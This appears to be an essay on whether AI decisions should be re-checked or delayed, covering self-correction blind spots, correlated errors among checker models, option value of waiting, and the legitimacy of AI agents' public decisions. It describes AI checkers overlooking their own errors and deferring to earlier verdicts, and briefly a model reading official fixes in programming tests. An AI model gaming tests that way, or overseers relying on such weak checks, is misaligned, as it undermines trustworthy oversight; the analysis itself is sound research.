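A second reading can miss mistakes partly because models overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports an average of 64.5% across the models it tested, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had the knowledge to find these errors. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, with no actual delay, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

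Newer models do better, but only on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their own answers. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong, then corrected | Right, then spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
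| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

In the logical formula task, the models had to find values that make a long formula true. This is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by putting the values in. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on this task, averaged over the five models. On the other tasks in the table, checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it, and the models spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. An agent that handles refunds could probably check that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid, but a second look would help less in judging whether the customer is lying.

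A required review may also repeat something the model has already done. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a checker contributes across 37 models and nine sets of problems:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Models gained least from checking their own answers. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason have less to gain because they already check their answers without being prompted. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

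### A fresh copy or a different model

A fresh copy of the model has no earlier reasoning to bias its review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. A fresh copy found 27.1% of the errors, while a second review in the original session found 22.7%. Planted errors made up 31.5% of the faults the fresh copy reported and 21.0% of those reported in the second review.

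On a score that combines both figures, the fresh copy clearly beat the original session's second review, but not its first. Song left out one run of the first review because its records looked unreliable. With that run included, the fresh copy would have beaten the first review too. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reviewing twice in the same session, but weak evidence that a fresh copy does better than a single review in the original session.

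A fresh copy of a model doesn't check that model's answers independently. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The researchers hid who had written each answer, so the checkers weren't simply favoring answers labeled as their own. Perhaps whatever led a model to give a wrong answer also led it to accept that answer when checking.

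In Lu and colleagues' tests, models gained most when a model from another family, usually one from another developer, checked their answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave several models the same 30 texts, which contained 150 planted errors. In the main comparison, a fresh copy of Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85, compared with 64 for two fresh copies of Opus 4.6. If each model's chance of finding an error had been unrelated to whether the other found it, we would expect them to have found about 96 together.

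Some of that advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 texts where a comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results also varied a lot between runs. Three sets of reviews by fresh copies of Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the same texts.

A different checker also has to be capable enough to catch the mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better in Song's experiment than Opus 4.6 did reviewing its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on mathematical proofs, found that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch, and that Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers, marked nearly everything correct. Madison similarly argued of the Senate in *Federalist 62* that a body meant to correct a fault "ought itself to be free from it".

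### Errors that many models share

Correlated errors, mistakes that several checkers share, limit what a second model can add. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

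In the example with 10 errors, each checker misses 40%, so the share both miss is 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the checkers are independent, *ρ* is 0 and 1.6 errors remain. In the case with invisible errors, *ρ* is 0.5 and 2.8 remain.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts both from their text and from their activations. With one method of reading the activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In our example, using models from different families would therefore reduce the errors missed by both from 2.5 to 2.2. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each checker missed 30% of errors instead of 40%, both would miss only 1.7. The benefit of using different families was similarly small in the researchers'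 own data. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't, and with another method of reading the activations, the figure was slightly higher for different families.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that checkers from other model families helped most. But in Gorbett and colleagues' test, neither model had written the claims. A different model may be useful mainly because it doesn't share the first model's tendency to overlook its own mistakes, which wouldn't help when neither model wrote the claim.

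Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)), and adding more similar judges would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

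Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people amount to four to six votes.

A majority vote can also reject the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Two legislative chambers avoid this problem because either can stop a bill alone. An operator could let any one checker stop a decision, but this would cause more false alarms.

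Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). On programming tasks the figure was 7.9%. Voting among these models could not have produced a right answer to any of those problems, although a model can sometimes spot an error in a solution to a problem it can't solve. Chen would have predicted only about 2% for the mathematics problems from the correlations between pairs of models. Measuring checkers in pairs therefore understates how often they all fail together.

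Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the models. It also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

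Before they rely on a second check, operators can plant errors in old decisions and count how many the second checker finds among those the first one missed. In the example, four errors remain after the first check. A second check would find 2.4 of them if the checks were independent, but only 1.2 if a quarter of all the errors were invisible to both.

### Errors that persist from one try to the next

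Repeating a check can help only with errors that vary from one try to the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, asking each model every question six times. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. We can use the results to compare how often a model was wrong on one try with how often it would be wrong on four tries out of four.

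| Model | Wrong on a single try | Wrong on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, it nearly always does so on every try, so asking it again would expose few of its errors unless its wrong answers differed. Asking Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite again would be more useful, since it gets about half as many questions wrong on all four tries as on a single try. On average across the 18 models, persistent errors and those that vary between tries each account for roughly half of the shortfall on the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly on four tries each.

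The four versions differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake on a set of four, its mistakes were usually on only one version, and it got the other three right every time. A second reading that presents the case differently may therefore catch an error that an identical reading would repeat. Showing the same version to another model may not catch it. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers.

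People make different mistakes from models. The human testers did worst on mathematics and logic and best on pictures, and the models did the opposite. So a person may be a more useful second reader than another model, even if she makes more mistakes overall. But these proportions won't carry over to loans or refunds, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and misread pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers.

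### Readings spaced over time

None of these methods needs time to pass between checks. Song argues that a delay makes no difference to a fresh copy but didn't test this. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) provides some evidence for it. In each of two sessions, a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, mostly on the same tasks (the correlation between sessions was 0.92). It failed 83 of the tasks all eight times, so coming back to them later didn't help.

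Doing the checks at different times can make the second one worse if the later checker sees the earlier verdict. Song reports an earlier pilot in which models reviewed work in stages, and those that could see previous conclusions merely agreed with them, much like Brown and Garlick's trusting legislators. Running the checks at the same time prevents this, as would hiding the first verdict.

Some checks have to happen in order. When a committee amends a bill, its changes can introduce new faults, so someone must read the amended text. Similarly, when one model corrects a contract and another checks the corrections, the second must wait for the first to finish, but perhaps for only two minutes.

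A delay between readings can help because a different checker may do the second one. Vermeule (2011) proposes that the US Supreme Court should need two successive decisions to create binding law. If some years pass between them, new judges may hear the second case, and other lawyers will probably argue it. A person who checks a machine's decision also needs time to study the file, and the public can use the gap between readings to object.

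For a machine, the different checker may be a model that doesn't exist yet. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 85.7% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try, and Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%. An operator who rechecks old decisions whenever a better model comes out may find errors that no current model can find. That is a poor reason to delay a decision the operator could still reverse after the new model finds a mistake, but a better reason to delay an irreversible one, such as demolishing a building. Even then, it applies only if the decision can wait for months and the operator actually runs the check.

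## Information: when waiting lets the facts arrive

Checking a decision again only helps if the facts that would correct it already exist. Sometimes they don't, and the decider has to either act without them or wait.

Suppose a farm agency is thinking of releasing a foreign beetle that eats a troublesome weed. If the beetle eats only the weed, the release gains 100, in thousands of dollars. If it also eats wheat, the release loses 120, because nobody can call the beetles back. The agency's experts think there is a 0.6 chance that the beetle is safe, so releasing it now is worth:

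0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

The agency could instead shut some beetles in a greenhouse with wheat for a month and see what they eat. Assume that this trial always gives the right answer, and that the month costs 10 whatever the result, mostly because the weed keeps spreading. The agency would then release the beetle only if it was safe, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

If the agency only compares releasing the beetle now with never releasing it, it will go ahead, since 12 is more than 0, and overlook a third choice worth four times as much.

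It overlooked what economists call option value, which Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, define as the gain from being able to learn if you hold off at first. Waiting a month would be worth 12 − 10 = 2 without a trial and is worth 50 with one, so the option value is 48. That equals the expected loss the trial prevents, 0.4 × 120.

Waiting has value when the results are uncertain, the act is irreversible, and the delay produces information, as Livermore (2013) explains in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, a study of offshore oil. Even a decider with no aversion to risk should wait under these conditions, like the agency in the study's example, which counts every dollar of gain and loss equally.

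A plain comparison can also make people give up too soon. If the beetle had only a 0.3 chance of being safe, releasing it now would be worth −54, so the agency might drop the idea even though waiting for the trial would be worth 20.

### The forest argument

Two 1974 papers established this result. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examined when to develop wild land whose future value is unknown.

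Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of Arrow and Fisher's argument. A government can mine a forest now or decide later, when it will know more. Mining now brings an immediate benefit *B*. With probability *p*, the mine will turn out to do a net harm *H* in the later period, and otherwise it will do good. If the government could restore the forest for free, it should mine now whenever *B* is above zero, since it could undo the mine on learning that it was harmful. If it can't restore the forest, it should mine now only if:

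*B* > *p* × *H* / (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. A government that waits can still open the mine if the news is good, so it gets the later benefits either way and they don't affect the comparison. By waiting, it gives up *B* and avoids a *p* chance of *H*. The right-hand side is the option value. For the beetle, *B* is the 10 lost by waiting a month, and *r* is negligible over that time. Since 10 is less than 0.4 × 120 = 48, the agency should wait.

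The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. Economists have disputed how far it holds when the decider can choose how much to do. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it still holds widely in those cases and that the real exceptions are unusual.

### Option value in law

Lawmakers also make commitments that they can't fully take back. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat a new law as an investment. Lawmakers pay to produce it, can't recover the cost if it proves ineffective or circumstances change, and can usually postpone it. A later model by Parisi and co-authors, which Fagan and Khan summarise, favours delay to the extent that four things are true:

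- The cost of making the law is sunk.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain.
- The value of having the law is rising over time.
- The law would do little good in the short term.

A machine that drafted laws at almost no cost would weaken the first condition, although businesses would still spend money to comply and couldn't get it back. The other three conditions don't depend on who drafts the law or how quickly.

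Judges face the same problem when they decide whether to close a bankrupt firm. Baird and Morrison (1999), in *Optimal Timing and Legal Decisionmaking*, argue that liquidation comes too soon if we only compare what the assets would sell for with what the firm can expect to earn. They add that the judge makes the decision but has little control over its timing, while those who control the timing have no incentive to get it right. Replacing the judge with a faster machine would not solve that problem.

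The D.C. Circuit (2015), a US federal appeals court, ruled that the Department of the Interior could weigh the option value of delaying offshore oil leases in words, without calculating it. The Center for Sustainable Economy had challenged the department's five-year leasing plan, arguing that it should have put a number on that value. The court agreed that delay has value, because over time drilling gets safer and people learn more about the damage that fossil fuels do. But a calculation would have required estimates of how quickly several technologies would improve, and of harms and benefits that nobody yet knew about. The department had postponed lease sales in two Arctic seas until late in the plan so that it could gather more information.

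The judges called their ruling narrow and suggested that ignoring a well-established method might be irrational. A language model could now do the arithmetic in seconds and show which estimates affect the answer most. It would still have to guess many of the same unknowns, so its answer could look more precise than the evidence justified.

### Acts that can be undone

Now suppose a cheap spray can wipe out the beetles after a month. If they turn out to eat wheat, the agency loses only 15 in all, including the spray. Releasing now is then worth:

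0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 = 54

This is better than the 50 from waiting, because the agency learns from the fields what it would have learned from the greenhouse, and the weed doesn't have an extra month to spread. Acting first remains better as long as the total loss from a bad release is less than 25 and the damage shows within the month, while the spray still works.

A cooling-off period for online purchases works the same way, because the buyer learns about the product by opening the parcel. If an AI agent's actions are easy to reverse, a regulator could likewise require a working way to undo them instead of a waiting period.

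Some decisions are between an option that can be reversed later and one that can't. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of Yellowstone's geysers. Congress can keep them and later change its mind, but if it lets a company use the hot water to generate electricity, the geysers may stop for good. Waiting for information therefore usually favours leaving things as they are. But an agent that leaves a patient untreated may also do something irreversible, so inaction does not always keep options open.

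The irreversible step may also come earlier than it seems. Livermore points out that the government largely gives up its option when it sells an oil lease, because the company then decides whether and when to drill. Similarly, a purchasing agent may commit its owner by accepting a supplier's terms weeks before any payment. A forced delay just before the payment would then be too late to preserve the choice.

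The cost of undoing a decision can rise after it is made, sometimes because somebody deliberately raises it. Bocconi's *When to Step in* describes a study by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren of when regulators should approve a business activity in advance and when they should let it start and reverse it if it does harm. A company that has bought a rival can merge the two firms' systems, making the purchase harder to undo. The equivalent in the beetle example would be a seller breeding beetles that resist the spray. The agency would have released them expecting to lose at most 15, but could lose 120. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that regulators lean towards advance approval in digital markets, where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are both high. They also warn that the threat of reversal can deter businesses from good projects.

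Sometimes acting is the only way to learn. Fisher and Krutilla's main result assumes that the evidence comes from research that doesn't depend on developing the land. Without that assumption, they accept that some development may be worthwhile for the information it provides, even if it is irreversible and turns out to be a mistake. The decider can often limit the damage by starting small. The agency could release the beetles on an island, and a shop could try its agent's new refund rule on one customer in a hundred. Fisher and Krutilla note that this isn't possible with the atmosphere, because nobody can set aside a separate piece of it for an experiment.

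### A model that predicts the result

Thinking faster doesn't change the numbers in the beetle example. If a model replaces the experts and reaches the same 0.6 in a second instead of a week, releasing now is still worth 12 and waiting for the trial is still worth 50, because the uncertainty is about what the beetle eats. A faster decider helps only if it can get the evidence sooner or predict it.

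Suppose a model uses the beetle's genome and everything known about its relatives to predict immediately whether the beetle is safe. The agency releases the beetle if the model predicts that it is safe, and otherwise drops the plan. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right.

- If the beetle is safe, the model approves it with probability *a*. This contributes 0.6 × *a* × 100 = 60*a*.
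- If the beetle is unsafe, the model wrongly approves it with probability 1 − *a*. This costs 0.4 × (1 − *a*) × 120 = 48(1 − *a*).

The value of following the model is therefore:

60*a* − 48(1 − *a*) = 108*a* − 48

A perfect model would be worth 60, 10 more than the trial, because no time is lost. The model matches the trial's 50 when *a* is 98/108, or about 91%. If the model is right less than about 56% of the time, following it is worth less than 12, so the agency would do better to ignore it and release the beetle.

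The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate with safe and unsafe beetles. Suppose 60% of beetles are safe, and two models each classify 91% of all beetles correctly. The first approves every safe beetle but stops only 77.5% of the unsafe ones, so following it is worth 49.2. The second stops every unsafe beetle and approves 85% of the safe ones, so following it is worth 51. Only the second model is worth more than the trial.

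The agency also has to know the model's real accuracy. If the agency believes that *a* is 95%, it will expect to gain 54.6 and skip the trial. If *a* is really 85%, it will gain 43.8 on average, less than it would have gained by waiting. Testing the model on 50 past releases would not measure its accuracy precisely enough, since a score of 91% could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. The model might also have read about those releases in its training data, in which case the test would measure its memory.

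A model that gives the probability that each beetle is safe is more useful than one that gives only a yes or no, provided its probabilities are calibrated. This means, for example, that of the beetles with a predicted 90% chance of being safe, 90% are safe. The agency can then decide case by case whether a trial is worth the wait.

| Chance that the beetle is safe | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting for the trial | Value of giving up now | Best choice |
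|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −109 | −5 | 0 | Give up |
| 60% | 12 | 50 | 0 | Wait |
| 90% | 78 | 80 | 0 | Wait |
| 95% | 89 | 85 | 0 | Release |

Waiting is best when the probability is between 10% and about 92%. A good model would put many beetles outside this range, and those beetles would not need the trial. Waiting would be less common but still worthwhile for the rest.

An overconfident model would lead the agency to skip trials it needed. Suppose a model was as overconfident about beetles as Qwen3.8-27B was about the questions in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the model gave a 97.4% chance that a beetle was safe, the agency would release it without a trial, expecting to gain about 94. But the true chance would be 75.6%, so the release would be worth about 46, less than the roughly 66 from waiting.

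### Evidence that can come sooner, and evidence that can't

Machines can find some evidence much faster than people. Another country may have already run the greenhouse trial and published the result in a language nobody at the agency reads. If a machine finds the report in a day, the loss from delay falls from 10 to about 0.3, and waiting is worth almost 60. If the law still required a full month's wait, nearly all of the loss of 10 would be unnecessary.

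GPT-5.6-sol found existing answers in this way when it read the official fixes in Sun and colleagues' programming tests. When it no longer had access to them, its extra reasoning didn't fully make up for the loss.

Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment too. Fisher and Krutilla noted that people might be able to work out from basic physics what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere, without continuing to burn fossil fuels to find out. Faster computers help here, but only where people already understand the process well enough to simulate it. For example, what a simulated beetle eats depends on how its programmers wrote the simulation, so it may not match what a real beetle eats.

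Other evidence depends on events that computation can't speed up. Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild relative of maize that grows back every year and was found on a Mexican mountainside due for development. They estimated that a successful cross with ordinary maize could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing. A model might suggest the most promising crosses in an afternoon, but someone would still have to plant them and wait for the next season to find out whether they grow back and yield well.

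The delay can be much longer when harm builds up slowly. Fisher and Krutilla's example is the chlorofluorocarbons once used in refrigerators. Most of the gas escapes only after people scrap the refrigerators and the containers decay. It then damages the ozone layer, and the resulting skin cancers take further time to appear. By the time doctors could count the cases, much more gas would already be on its way to the ozone layer. Waiting to see the harm would be a poor way to learn. It would be better to stop using the chemicals early, while evidence came in from elsewhere.

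People's reactions also take time. Regulators in America and Europe approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Critics later pointed to growing evidence that Facebook was trying to suppress competitors, and by 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission was suing the company over anti-competitive practices. Some of that evidence presumably concerned what Facebook and its rivals did after the purchase, which even a regulator able to read the 2014 documents in an hour could only have guessed at.

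Slow evidence isn't always worth waiting for. If each month of delay reduces the value of a trial by 10, a trial that takes *m* months is worth 60 − 10*m*. A trial longer than 4.8 months is therefore worth less than releasing the beetle now, which is worth 12. If it took a full year to find out whether the beetle eats wheat, the farm agency should not wait for proof. A machine that cut the trial to three months would give the agency a reason to wait, because waiting would then be worth 30.

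The need for more information is still a reason to delay when a machine decides, but the right length of wait may change. That length depends on how soon the evidence can arrive and how well the machine can predict it, and better machines may change both.

### Delays in which nobody gathers evidence

If the beetles spend the month in a sealed box and nobody offers them wheat, the agency learns nothing. It has paid 10 to face the same choice, and waiting was worth 2 instead of 50. Similarly, leaving a forest standing keeps the chance of finding a useful plant, but Fisher and Krutilla expect the knowledge to come from research into the species that live there. Without that research, the government gives up the income from development and is no better informed.

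A rule that forces a delay to get information should therefore name the missing fact, who will look for it and when they expect to have it. If no one can name any of these, the delay needs another justification. The person looking should not gain from a particular answer, as the company selling the beetles would, unless someone else can check the work.

When an AI agent makes the decision, the result also has to reach its context. Suppose the greenhouse staff find on day 12 that the beetles eat wheat and record it in a file that the agent never opens. When the agent resumes on day 30, it still puts the chance that the beetles are safe at 0.6. If its instructions tell it to release the beetles after a month unless it has heard of a problem, it will release them. A safer instruction would be to release them only after receiving a favourable result from the greenhouse, however long that takes.

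## Legitimacy: time for people to learn, object and consent

Suppose a city lets an AI agent redesign its bus routes every night. On Tuesday the agent decides to close the stop outside an eye clinic from Wednesday morning. Assume the decision is right. The agent had all the facts, a second model found no mistake, and commuters save far more time than the clinic's patients lose. Waiting would not improve the decision. Yet patients who turn up on Wednesday to find no bus have a fair complaint, because nobody told them about the change or asked what they thought.

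If the city answers that the patients would have lost the argument anyway, they still have only the city's word that the decision is correct, and the city would have said the same about a wrong one. Whether the decision is correct also depends on how many minutes saved by commuters justify a longer walk for someone who can barely see, and the patients have as much standing to argue about that as anyone else.

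In *Principles of Legislation* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends slow lawmaking on similar grounds. He holds that we should take lawmaking seriously because law affects the freedom and interests of everyone in the community. He compares it to marriage, which, according to the Book of Common Prayer, nobody should enter into lightly.

Waldron's *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* also lists what a government must provide before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone. The list includes an impartial hearing, a lawyer, time to prepare a case, a chance to present evidence, reasons that respond to that evidence, and some right of appeal. It has no exception for people who are plainly guilty, so a court that convicted a guilty man an hour after his arrest would still wrong him by denying him time to prepare a case.

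### Contesting, preparing and respect

Someone who defends a delay on grounds of legitimacy may mean that it lets people contest the decision, lets them prepare to comply, or shows them respect.

People need time to contest a decision before it is final, and time to prepare for it afterwards. The patients can contest the closure only while the city can still change the plan. They need a settled plan before they prepare, since a patient who arranges lifts for a closure that the city then drops has wasted her effort.

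Publishing a bill between its readings gives people time to contest it. A farmer who reads a bill after its second reading in the House of Commons can ask members to amend the clause that would ruin her. If she writes just before third reading, they can correct little more than wording errors, so she can only hope that they defeat the whole bill. Once the bill becomes law, any gap before it takes effect lets her prepare but not object. The US Constitution doesn't require three readings, as Vermeule points out, though some state and foreign constitutions do.

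US federal agencies give people time to contest a new rule and time to prepare to comply with it, through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to send in evidence and arguments. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments, and it publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. In most cases the rule can't take effect until at least 30 days later. An agency can skip the comment period or the 30-day wait for good cause, such as an emergency.

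The claim about respect is harder to separate from the other two. Waldron quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws conveys indifference to their "powers of self-determination". People can't plan their lives around a rule they have never seen. But a delay doesn't show them respect if nobody tells them about it or reads their objections. Respect is a reason to give people time to contest and prepare, but little reason to delay any further.

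### The same delay for people and machines

The case for making machines wait on these grounds rests mainly on contesting:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision owes the people bound by it a real chance to contest it before it becomes final.
2. Contesting a decision takes those people time, however quickly someone made it.
3. So whoever makes a serious decision owes those people time, whether the decider is a person or a machine.

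When a machine decides, "whoever" means the people or organisation that put it in charge, because the city, not the machine, owes the patients a hearing.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them and have them impartially reconsidered within a set time, but only if the reconsideration is "more than theatrical". Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, the company providing the system must not choose which complaints they hear, and a successful complaint must be able to lead to a remedy.

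The word "serious" also matters, because not every binding decision needs a hearing. Drivers must obey a traffic light, for example, without getting one. Waldron's list covers only penalties, stigma and serious losses, and Fuller warned lawyers against their habit of turning every function of government into a court case.

The first premise also allows a city to act before hearing objections, as long as it can undo the decision. It could close an ordinary stop on Wednesday and reopen it on Friday if passengers objected. But that would be a poor way to treat patients who might lose some of their sight if they missed an injection.

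### Consent given in advance

One objection to the first premise is that people can consent in advance. The city's voters elected a council, and the council held hearings before it put the agent in charge of the buses. On this view, the patients had their chance to object then, and the city doesn't owe them another one every night.

Many of the agent's decisions need no hearing beyond those the council held when it delegated them. Nobody expects a new hearing before the agent holds a bus for two minutes to keep it from catching up with the bus in front. People at the council's hearings could foresee decisions like that and object to them in general, but they could hardly have objected to closing the clinic's stop, which nobody had yet suggested. Looser instructions from the council make the agent's decisions harder to foresee, so the original hearings become a weaker substitute for later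 ones.

American law often treats delegation as a reason for more procedure. An article published by the law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that when legislatures delegate lawmaking to agencies, safeguards exist to make the agencies deliberate properly and to let courts review the results. The article describes it as ironic that none of these safeguards apply to the legislature itself. Even an agency that Congress created by democratic vote must normally consult the public on each new rule.

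Consent to a machine can also go out of date without a vote. If the supplier updates the model after the hearings, the same instructions may produce different bus routes, and the hearings will have covered only the old model.

Still, the objection shows that some of the delay can come before the agent starts making decisions. The council could spend three months consulting the public on detailed limits. For example, the limits might let the agent retime buses at any time but require notice and a hearing before it closes a stop. The agent could then act instantly within those limits, and the public could save its time for the decisions it cares about most.

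### Consulting or simulating the public

Software can now consult people so quickly that the second premise may seem doubtful. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer that in two days talked to more than 90 people for 45 minutes each. It asked about their lives and policies such as the minimum wage. A language model then used each transcript to estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the person would support a proposal. Participants could see and dispute the model's estimate.

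In one experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored other participants' views and recorded experiences rated the decisions as more legitimate, which is good evidence that software can help the losing side accept a result. Exploring them did not consistently make people more willing to engage with each other, perhaps because it sometimes drew attention to their divisions.

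Running the interviews at the same time meant they finished sooner, but each person still talked for 45 minutes, and 90 such interviews take up 67.5 hours of people's time. The participants had signed up through a recruitment website, whereas a city would first have to find its clinic's patients. If they come once a month for injections, a poster at the stop would take a month to reach them all, though a text message from the clinic could reach most of them in a minute.

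Simulating the public can improve the proposal that the city publishes, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to contest it. Suppose a model correctly predicts, without interviewing anyone, that 80% of the patients would oppose the closure, and lists their reasons. The city now has better information, but the patients still don't know that their stop is about to close, so they can't correct the prediction, complain to a newspaper or vote against the mayor. They may also know things that are in no database, such as that the path to the next stop floods every autumn.

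The objection is more convincing if the public has the software too. A patient's own AI assistant could watch for notices, explain the plan to her and draft an objection in minutes. She would then need less time, though she might still want to talk to other patients and agree on a joint response, and some patients would have no assistant. If the only parties affected were two haulage firms whose agents were swapping delivery slots, a few seconds might be enough. The second premise still holds, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days, because the right delay depends on who is affected and what help they have. It may get shorter as their tools improve.

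### Emergencies

If a bridge on the route cracks, the agent should divert the buses at once. The city still owes people a hearing, but it could hold one the following week and let the diversion lapse unless someone renews it, much as Blackman proposed for emergency laws.

Emergency procedures can become routine. New Zealand's Parliament can pass bills under "urgency", shortening or skipping some of the usual stages. A media release on Scoop for a 2008 lecture by Waldron quotes him criticising "constant recourse to urgency" in a parliament that also has no second chamber. He argued that New Zealanders defended the removal of each safeguard separately, without considering how many they had removed. According to *Parliamentary Recklessness* (2008), a summary by the lecture's host, Maxim Institute, he thought careful procedure was essential for public trust as well as for better laws.

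Operators of AI agents have a new excuse for urgency, that their rivals' agents won't wait. But a race between operators isn't an emergency for the people affected, and no operator falls behind by obeying a rule that delays them all equally. Someone other than the operator should decide what counts as an emergency.

### Who gains from the delay

Each week of delay benefits the people who prefer the old route and hurts the commuters, because the old route keeps running while the city waits. Organised groups are also better at using the time. A bus company may pay lawyers to read every notice, while the patients depend on someone telling them.

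These are real drawbacks, but a very short delay is worse for people who aren't organised. Suppose the bus company needs five days to reply to a proposal, and the patients' association needs 40 because it meets once a month. The city will hear only from the company if it allows ten days, but from both if it allows 45. Any further time mostly helps those who want to stop the change altogether. The city should therefore set a closing date and contact the patients directly instead of waiting for them to find the notice.

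The bias towards the status quo is harder to remove. The city can listen to everyone's objections without letting anyone block the decision, and then close the stop on the date it announced, but the commuters will still have lost 45 days. If the old arrangement is seriously harming people, for example through unsafe drinking water, they have a stronger claim to a quick decision than others have to a long consultation.

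### What people accept from machines

If people want a chance to object only because machines make mistakes, they should care less about that chance as machines improve. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features.

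| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
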